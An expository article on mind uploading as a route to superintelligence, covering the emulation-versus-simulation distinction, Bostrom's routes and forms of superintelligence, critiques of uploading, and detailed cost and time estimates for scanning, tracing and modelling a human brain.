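# Mind uploading as a route to superintelligence, and whether emulated humans count as AI

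## What mind uploading is and where it stands among the routes to superintelligence

Mind uploading would copy a particular person's mind, with its memories and character, from a brain into a computer. Most proposals rely on whole brain emulation. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and how they interact, and run the model, which should then behave as the original brain would have. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) also counts the gradual replacement of a brain's biological parts with artificial ones as uploading. The person-like mind that runs as an emulation is called an "upload", "em", "digital person" or, most plainly, "emulated human".

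Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It finds meaningful progress towards whole-brain models only in small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

An emulated human would begin with roughly the abilities of the person whose brain it copies. But as software, it could run faster than a brain, exist in many copies and be changed in ways no surgeon could change living tissue. Some authors therefore count emulation among the routes to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields of thought.

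### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues sharply distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", which many writers treat as synonyms. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation does this by carrying out the same internal causal steps as the target, at some chosen level of biological detail.

They take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), who also put it in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current input I to the next state, and a second rule g turns the state into output:

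x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's, within a tolerance, when both start from matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same function as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This relabelling allows a number in a computer's memory to represent a voltage in a cell. A model is not an emulation if its inner dynamics differ from the brain's even after relabelling, though a well-chosen G may still give it the right outputs.

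No model of a brain can be expected to reproduce the original's behavior exactly, because chaotic systems diverge after even the smallest difference in starting state, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard will do something the original could have done, even if the original does something else.

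Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same stored trace that the writer uses, or report that there was none.

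The survey adds two thresholds. A model covers the "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. A "minimal brain emulation" is the least a model must contain to be a candidate, on scales such as the accuracy of its wiring, the variety of its cell types and its capacity to change with experience. Fidelity is measured separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation by its construction and still be a poor one. The definition also doesn't specify the level of detail, and experts disagree on whether modelling whole neurons is enough or the model must include individual molecules.

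### Where the idea came from, and its attraction

The best-known thought experiment about mind uploading comes from the computer scientist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In it, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do the same job. Moravec argued that if nothing changes at any single step, the person should still be there after the last neuron is replaced. In his essay *After Life*, he also estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work. He put the retina's work at about a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by an intermediate factor of 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions per second.

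The serious engineering literature on mind uploading begins with Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The roadmap divides the project into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running a model of that size. The workshop's organisers kept ethics, personal identity and the theory of mind off the agenda, and asked what one would have to measure and compute.

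Mind uploading attracts people because it seems to require little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and knowledge of the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next, but not an explanation of why a patch of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence arises. In their example, if the brain binds separate features into one concept through synchronised oscillations, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate in the same way, whether or not its builders know what the oscillations are for. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013), Sandberg describes the result as a copy of biological intelligence that its makers need not understand. Bostrom likewise wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

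Even if builders can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, they may still need a great deal of theory about neurons. The roadmap acknowledges that they need some understanding of function, if only to recognise which data matter and to tell whether a test has gone well. The 2025 survey lists the question of which biological details a faithful emulation requires as unresolved.

Progress through emulation might come suddenly or gradually. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby, better lock-picks would yield nothing for years and then everything at once. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in every detail and understanding it,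 and that partial understanding would already be useful for building other AI. He still thought emulation unusually likely to bring a sudden jump if brain imaging and computing ran far ahead of neuroscience. Bostrom leaned towards the gradual picture. In his article for The Conversation, he expected a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, to come before a faithful one. He expected the research to spill over even earlier into neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any individual's brain.

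### Bostrom's five routes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses five possible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

Artificial intelligence here means de novo AI, which people design or train without copying any particular brain. It becomes more capable as developers find better methods or use more computing power, and its progress may speed up once it can improve its own design. In 2014, nobody knew which method would work. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, records Bostrom's view that the path to AI was less clear than the path to emulation and that progress toward AI might be discontinuous.

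One brute-force fallback was to rerun evolution inside a computer until intelligence appeared. Bostrom estimated that this would take between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is a year's work at one arithmetic operation per second. In the discussion that Grace led, Christiano estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too few. Another participant pointed out that Bostrom's figure covers only the neurons and omits the computation needed to test each generation for intelligence. These estimates rule out only this method. Today's language models learn from human writing, which requires neither a replay of evolution nor a brain scan, and Bostrom's assessment of AI is now the most dated of his five.

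Emulation takes the opposite approach to the missing theory by starting with a working human brain, which already exists. The gain in intelligence comes afterwards, from faster hardware, copying and changes to the software. The obstacle is engineering on a very large scale, which involves microscopes, image analysis, models of every relevant cell type and a computer large enough to run the result. The same notes in *SRG 4* group emulation with biological enhancement as routes likely to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies.

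Improved biological cognition would raise the intelligence of living people. Better nutrition offers modest gains. Genetic methods offer more, especially iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into one human generation, and "spell-checking", which removes the harmful mutations every genome carries. According to *SRG 4*, such methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has yet lived. Drugs look less promising. In a passage on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom argues that the brain depends on a delicate balance of many factors, especially while the embryo develops, so flooding it with some chemical is unlikely to make it work much better.

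Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the ultimate limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in any biological cortex, however enhanced. He still found enhancing human brains perhaps the most attractive route, though an indirect one, because cleverer people would bring about machine superintelligence sooner and be more competent to oversee its arrival.

A brain-computer interface is an implant that exchanges signals directly with the brain. Its advocates hope for perfect recall or instant arithmetic. *SRG 4* lists Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks. Eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain so well that it is hard for an implant to do better. The brain's own processing is probably the tighter bottleneck, and a higher-bandwidth connection would not improve it.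 One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Emulation avoids these difficulties because an emulation does not run on a biological brain.

The last route is to improve networks of people, or of people and machines. A network becomes more capable when its members communicate better, when incentives match the common purpose, and when institutions pool scattered information. Companies, scientific fields and the internet are the usual examples, and all have been improving for a long time. They are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes on Bostrom's next chapter, says that an organisation such as a large retailer reacts to events no faster than the employee on the spot, and that its cleverness is in procedures it developed months or years before.

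The number of routes gave Bostrom some confidence that superintelligence will be reached, because if one fails, another may succeed. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that the routes are not independent, and that only the digital ones have a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. The objection is persuasive, since Bostrom himself thought most of the routes would end in machine superintelligence. Emulation is the only route he listed that starts from an individual human mind and produces software.

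### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect can surpass the human one. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is an emulation running on fast hardware. The study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote a passage from his book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. The physical world would seem almost motionless to such a mind, which could reduce this handicap by living in a virtual environment.

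EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains is far beyond that of any current cognitive system. Such a system does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. Copying an emulated human could supply the members.

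Adding members to a group may increase its output less than proportionally. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the inability of large scientific communities to notice and absorb their members' work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The counts fit both explanations, and under either one, a million copies of a good researcher would produce much less than a million times the output.

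A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster or more numerous than we are. This form is the hardest to reach through emulation, because an exact copy of a human brain has the same abilities as the original, so someone would have to change its design.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are a fast mind, a large group and a mind of higher quality. They are good at different tasks, and so differ in what he calls "direct reach". Each could build the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". The notes in *Superintelligence 5* also list his reasons for expecting digital minds to go further than biological ones in every form. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, a computer can be larger than a brain, and people can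 easily edit and duplicate software. The switching speeds are for single components, and do not by themselves show how fast a model of billions of neurons would run.

### Reproducing function and reproducing consciousness

Mind uploading assumes that software can reproduce what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom base this assumption on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute anything a physical process can compute. If brain activity is such a computation, a computer can in principle perform it, although the thesis does not guarantee that any real computer could do so in a reasonable time.

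Sandberg and Bostrom's second assumption is scale separation, which means that at some level above the atom, finer detail stops making a difference to what the brain does. Computers have this property, so one can emulate a chip by tracking its bits and ignoring its electric currents. Turbulent fluids don't, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like them in this respect.

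In a talk at the Medical University of Vienna in February 2026, Johannes Jaeger attacked the supposition that running a model of a brain would produce a mind. The talk appeared in print both as *The Cyborg Myth* and as Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he accuses believers in uploading of mistaking the map for the territory, because a model of a brain is an abstraction that researchers make for their own purposes.

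He makes the same objection to Moravec's neuron replacement. Gradual replacement works for a ship's planks because each plank has a fixed and known function. But a neuron grows, maintains itself, responds to hormones and to neighbouring cells that are not neurons, and behaves differently according to its history. Anyone who assumes that a device could take over a neuron's whole function, or that only its electrical spikes matter, is assuming the conclusion.

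Other critics share the doubt. In *A Defense of Substrate-Dependence in the Sciences of the Mind*, Figdor (2026) argues against the principle that a type of mental state, such as episodic memory, does not restrict which physical systems can have it. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) argues that people who hope to survive as uploads assume, without examining it, that the uploaded system would be conscious.

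That objection matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live on in a computer, but much less to the question of superintelligence. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, holds that sufficiently similar emulations could replace people in almost any cognitive task, "regardless of whether we consider such systems to possess mental states". A proof, a chip design or a military plan has the same effects whether or not its author felt anything while producing it.

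Sandberg and Bostrom had already separated these issues in their criteria for a successful emulation. A "social role-fit emulation" can do a normal human job, and at the limit, even people who knew the original could not tell the two apart by their answers. A "mind emulation" has conscious experience of the kind the original had. A "personal identity emulation" is a continuation of the original person. They argue that social role-fit emulation requires no strong metaphysical assumption, while mind emulation requires at least that different physical systems can have the same mental states.

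Shulman's reply answers the objection about consciousness but not Jaeger's claim that no one could list all the functions of a living cell, even in principle. Jaeger argues that the processes in a cell produce and maintain one another, so the rules of its behaviour keep changing from within and no model with fixed rules can cover everything the cell might do. If he is right, an emulation would not behave equivalently to the original brain, as the route to superintelligence requires.

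Yet the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Jaeger grants that the argument he draws on, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, excludes only complete simulations of a cell's behaviour. An emulated human could do useful work without matching everything its original might ever have done. On the roadmap's softer standard, it has to stay within the range of what the original could have done. Jaeger's examples of what organisms have and computers lack are self-manufacture, selfhood and sentience, none of which is a cognitive task at which an emulation would visibly fail. Experiments can measure how far the behaviour of real neurons departs from a model with fixed rules. Sandberg and Bostrom propose emulation itself as the test, since large discrepancies between an accurately scanned brain and its model would be evidence that some of what the brain does is not computable.

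## Scanning a human brain

That test would need an accurate scan of a whole brain, and nobody has yet scanned a mammal's brain in enough detail to attempt it. The scan would mainly produce a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Researchers have completed connectomes only for small animals. One of the largest covers 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many.

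Every connectome so far has come from dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it and image it. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

### Preserving the brain

Brain cells start to break down when blood stops flowing, so technicians have to halt the decay quickly. They usually pump an aldehyde such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels, which links neighbouring molecules together and holds the cells' structure in place. A team at the company 21st Century Medicine combined this with cryopreservation and won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. To win, the team had to produce electron microscope images from across the brain in which a person could trace neurons' branches without a break. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie,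 Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), no method has yet achieved this across an entire human brain.

Human brains are harder to preserve than those of laboratory animals, partly because of the law. Fixation can begin in an animal while its heart is still beating, but a human preservation team has to wait for legal death. By then the blood vessels are becoming harder to pump fluid through, and many specialists think this happens faster than the cells break down. Soaking the brain in fixative doesn't require pumping fluid through the vessels, but the chemical may take too long to reach the deep regions.

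McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them later. Between April and June 2025 they invited 46 practitioners, whom they found through their own networks and a conference's list of speakers, and 22 replied. The sample is small, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than scientists at large. Even so, respondents gave an average probability of 38% that today's methods, perfectly carried out in ideal conditions, would lose information needed for revival. They gave 36% to the risk of dying too far from a provider and 35% to the risk of a badly performed procedure. Each estimate assumes that everything else goes well, and the risks are too closely related for the estimates to be multiplied together.

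Survey respondents also estimated how long after cardiac arrest it would become impossible to trace 95% of synapses to their neurons, if cooling began within minutes. Most answers for when this would be 50% likely fell between 3–6 hours and 2–5 days.

In a seemingly more encouraging result, respondents gave an average 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. But they were asked to assume that preservation organisations had survived and that technology had advanced as far as the method would ever need. The question was also about "any people", so a single well-preserved brain would be enough. Their confidence also rests on the view, shared by 17 of the 21 who gave a standard answer, that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. Some respondents wanted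 experiments that read memories from preserved tissue before they would trust a wiring map as proof that the memories had survived.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be as thin as about 50 nanometres, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomics therefore needs voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart.

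Electron microscopes can image only a very thin section of tissue or the exposed face of a block. To image a whole volume, technicians either cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick or repeatedly shave the face of the block with a diamond knife or an ion beam, imaging each newly exposed surface. The brain is beyond recovery even before the cutting starts, because the aldehydes used to preserve the tissue form chemical links that no current technology can undo.

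Scanning a living brain would require a signal that passes through centimetres of tissue, captures detail at the scale of a synapse and leaves the cells unharmed. Tissue scatters light, so light microscopes can image single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but averages changes in blood flow over hundreds of thousands of neurons. X-rays penetrate well, and researchers can examine a dead sample under another microscope after X-raying it, but finer detail requires a higher dose, which damages tissue. Researchers have used X-rays to resolve single synapses only in specially prepared samples. The largest X-ray project, an Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE, aims to map a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which would show where cells lie but not how they connect.

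A living brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, and some of its synapses change within minutes. Better versions of today's living-brain scanners would therefore not be enough for a harmless scan, though these problems don't prove that one is impossible.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the electron microscope images in 2024. The microscope used 61 electron beams at once and cost about $4 million. Imaging the sample took 326 days, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). The images filled 1.4 petabytes, and software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses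 in them. The sample was slightly less than a millionth of a human brain.

Electron microscopy has the better resolution, with voxels about 4 nanometres wide in that dataset, and nearly all existing connectomes depend on it. However, its greyscale images show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors are at a synapse, and a working model may need some of those details.

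Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a finer beam. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are now 320 nanometres apart, so a light microscope can distinguish them. Tavakoli and colleagues published a method called LICONN in 2025 that used this approach on mouse brain tissue. It reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth with a standard confocal microscope, and its tracing was about as accurate as that of the best electron microscopy.

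The swollen tissue also accepts fluorescent antibodies that attach to chosen proteins. LICONN used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

LICONN's equipment is much cheaper than electron microscopy's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced electron microscope for this work costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about the same again for three to five years of maintenance, whereas LICONN needs no specialised machine. But expansion can distort tissue over long distances, and the gels may tear when handled. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would still have to cut it up.

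### How many microscopes a human brain would need

A mouse's brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels at 10 nanometres a side. The newest electron microscopes, with 91 beams, record between 100 and 200 million voxels a second once downtime is included. At 200 million, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain, and 20 would take about four. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so one microscope would need about 190,000 years at that speed, or about 380,000 at 100 million voxels a second.

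LICONN, which uses expansion microscopy, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

| Imaging method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Source of the imaging rate |
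|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope, 2020 | 0.33 | 3.6 million | Collins and colleagues |
| 61-beam electron microscope, 2024 | 1.14 | 1.05 million | Collins and colleagues |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope, 2024 (projected) | 3.6 | 333,000 | Collins and colleagues |
| 91-beam electron microscope at its best rate (projected) | 6.3 | 190,000 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Expansion microscopy with LICONN | 1.35 | 900,000 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
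| Expansion microscopy with optics 56 times faster | 75 | 16,000 | Hypothetical |

The range for electron microscopy is wide partly because the machines use voxels of different sizes. The beam-deflection microscope, which sweeps its beam over nine image tiles before moving the sample, records voxels a little over half the volume of those in the 91-beam projection. Adjusting for this reduces its estimate from 333,000 years to about 194,000, so the two separate estimates agree well. But the 333,000 figure is based on almost continuous running. With the 65% uptime that the machine's builders used in their own projection, it rises to about 490,000. The 190,000-year figure is therefore a fair estimate for the best current technology under favourable conditions, while the rates that laboratories have achieved on real cubic-millimetre samples imply at least a million years.

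The figure of 16,000 microscope-years is more speculative. LICONN's speed is limited by the microscope rather than the chemistry, and faster light microscopes have already imaged whole mouse brains, though at lower resolution. If these microscopes could read LICONN's samples 56 times faster without losing detail, the imaging time would fall from 900,000 microscope-years to 16,000. Nobody has yet built a system that combines that speed with that level of detail. Extra rounds of staining to identify more proteins would add imaging time.

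Even on the favourable figures, scanning a human brain would be an industrial project. If each electron microscope lasted five years, 190,000 microscope-years of scanning would require 38,000 microscopes. At $4 million each, they would cost about $150 billion before maintenance.

Cutting the brain into sections would also take a long time. One automated system, GridTape, can collect more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre, and would need 8.56 years to section a mouse brain. A human brain would take about 20,500 machine-years, although wider knives would shorten this. Even for a whole mouse brain, *The mind of a mouse* lists staining and lossless sectioning among the unsolved problems.

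The images would also need a lot of storage. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data. Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's storage capacity in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes. Collins and colleagues assume coarser voxels and one byte each, and estimate 206 exabytes, about a tenth as much, which would cost $2.3 billion to store on hard disks at 2023 prices. Compression makes the problem manageable, since a recent method shrank electron microscope images up to 128-fold without significantly harming the tracing. That would reduce even the larger estimate to about 20 exabytes.

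### Tracing the neurons and correcting the traces

Software first aligns neighbouring images, then assigns voxels to cells. It may mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge several neurons into one. People proofread the traced shapes by comparing them with the images and repairing these errors.

Proofreading a brain map is slow, even when the brain is an insect's. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is roughly half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and branch more. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells.

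Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 301 billion hours, or 150 million person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from the cortex to the entire brain. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where proofreading may take a different amount of time. The total could also be higher because the cortex sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick, too thin to contain the full length of a long axon. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours for a single mouse neuron of a difficult type, and that covers only the nearby branches of its axon.

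Google's PATHFINDER, described in a 2025 preprint, automates much of this work. It generates many ways of joining the traced fragments, and a second model, trained on neurons that people have checked, tests whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. The preprint reports an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality electron microscope images. If the same gain held for human tissue, 301 billion hours would fall to about 3.6 billion, or 1.8 million person-years. Mapping a human connectome would therefore require another large improvement.

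E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method delivers genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, usually by virus, so that each neuron makes its own random combination of the proteins. Technicians then expand the tissue and stain it for one group of markers after another. The combination works as a barcode, so if software loses an axon at a damaged section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

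Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 33 million possible barcodes. About 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one, but most would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues report a calculation that about 10 million neurons, out of 80 billion, would share both a barcode and a synapse with another neuron, and position could distinguish many of these. Delivery is a harder problem, and they cite an advanced virus, injected into the bloodstream, that reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death, and barcodes could not help with brains already in storage.

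### From billions of dollars to $100 million

*Scaling connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research foundation Wellcome, estimates that manually proofreading a complete mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. E11 Bio (2024) adapted Wellcome's cost estimates into a budget of $300 million for imaging, $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but in this budget its share exceeds 95% only at the very top of the range.

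Three years later, Schons estimated in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER. Schons also led the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the survey and *Building Brains on a Computer* are not independent sources.

PATHFINDER alone would not produce a drop that large. An 84-fold saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $83 million and $250 million, but imaging and segmentation would still cost hundreds of millions. To reach $100 million, those steps must become much cheaper too, presumably through expansion microscopy. Yet PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain comes from electron microscope images, and nobody has shown that barcodes work across a whole brain. Later in the same essay, Schons more cautiously estimates low hundreds of millions for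 a first mouse connectome and tens of millions for each one after it. There is a good case for a fall from billions to hundreds of millions, but the $100 million figure is a forecast that depends on several new methods working together.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies by about 1,000 and gets roughly $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for later ones, because the microscopes would already be paid for. This assumes current equipment prices and nearly automatic proofreading. Elsewhere he estimates that the first complete human emulation would cost tens of billions, which could easily be off by a factor of ten, so his figures for the connectome and the emulation are best read as orders of magnitude. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent to bring a human connectome down to about $1 billion. Proofreading a rodent neuron now costs around $1,000.

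### When a scan fails

Some failures would be visible in the images, such as missing or folded sections, patchy stain or tears in a gel. Even minor damage can cause large errors in the map, because one break in an axon's trace can disconnect every synapse beyond it. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. In some datasets, alignment software has reduced true misalignments to 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate the axon would still pass through about 30 misalignments, although not every misalignment breaks a trace.

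Other failures would not be visible in the images. The images could be sharp and the wiring correct even though the technicians had failed to stain for a protein that turned out to matter. Decay before fixation could also have altered synapses while leaving them traceable. The builders might notice such a fault only when the finished model behaved wrongly, and they would then have to work out whether the error came from the scan or the model.

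How well technicians can correct a bad scan depends on how they cut the brain. An ion beam vaporises each layer after imaging, and some systems with built-in knives discard each slice. Other methods keep the sections on tape or silicon wafers, so technicians can stain them again or retake a bad image. But they cannot recover tissue lost in cutting or structure that decayed before the fixative reached it.

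Teams can practice the procedure on mice and on donated human brains. If a scan failed while they were building a generic model of the human brain, they would lose time and money but could scan another donor's brain instead. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic models, built from many individuals' data. A person who wanted to be uploaded would have only one brain, so no other brain could be used if the scan failed.

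## Turning the scan into a working mind and testing the copy

A scan records a brain at a single moment. To turn it into a working mind, modellers would have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience, and find the right numbers for those rules. They would also need a way to test whether the finished model behaves like the original brain.

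### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome doesn't directly show how strong a synapse is, or whether a signal across it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Modellers can infer some of this from the images. In 2021, Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Software can also use the look of a fly neuron's synapses to predict which neurotransmitter the neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its neighbours.

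Other gaps are harder to fill. Neurons differ in their ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of the cell and so determine how it fires. They also respond to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons behave. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that often act as neuromodulators.

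An experiment on the worm suggests how much these omissions matter. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording how the others responded, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some neurons influence others through chemicals released outside synapses.

Recordings from a living brain could supply many of the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling each one apart. The best coverage is about 80% in young zebrafish and 50% in the worm. In mice, the most neurons recorded at once is about a million, roughly 1% of the brain, and the light used for imaging can't reach the deeper regions. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers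 can measure both, and applying the result to mammals.

Even good recordings may not be enough to determine the emulation's parameters. A neuron might fire ten times a second because it receives strong input and has a high threshold, or because it receives weak input and has a low one. Researchers can't tell which by only watching the neuron, but they can by blocking part of its input, because the two versions will respond differently.

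### From milliseconds to days

A model must reproduce processes that range from fast ones, such as the firing of a single neuron, to slow ones, such as the growth of new connections. Researchers understand the fast ones much better.

| Process | Timescale | State of the equations | What a model lacks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Milliseconds | Well established | Any activity at all |
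| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to seconds | Simple models fit recordings well | Correct responses to rapid or repeated signals |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours, with effects that can last for days or more | Rules fit particular laboratory experiments | New memories and skills |
| Rewiring | Days to weeks | No established general rule | Growth and loss of connections |

The simplest widely used model of firing is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

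τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u_rest is its resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ determines how fast the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published a more detailed model based on experiments on the squid's giant axon. It has separate equations for the channels that carry sodium and potassium, and it reproduces the shape of a real spike as well as its timing.

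Short-term plasticity makes a synapse temporarily weaker or stronger after recent use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resources, which then recover over time. If every spike uses 40% of what remains and there is no time to recover, the second spike has 60% of the effect of the first, and the third has 36%.

Long-term plasticity is the main candidate for how brains store memories. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the delay Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

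Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

The synapse strengthens when the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens when it fires just after. The constants A and τ set the size of the change and the width of the time window. This basic rule doesn't describe what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, so researchers have added terms for groups of spikes or for calcium entering the cell. Even the improved rules come mostly from experiments in which researchers make neurons fire in set patterns, and nobody knows how well these rules apply to the irregular activity of a living brain.

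Better data is hard to collect. Long-term changes unfold over hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions, which current instruments can't follow in detail in living tissue. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse require dead tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after learning. Rewiring is even harder to model, because researchers only partly understand why a neuron forms a synapse with one neighbour rather than another.

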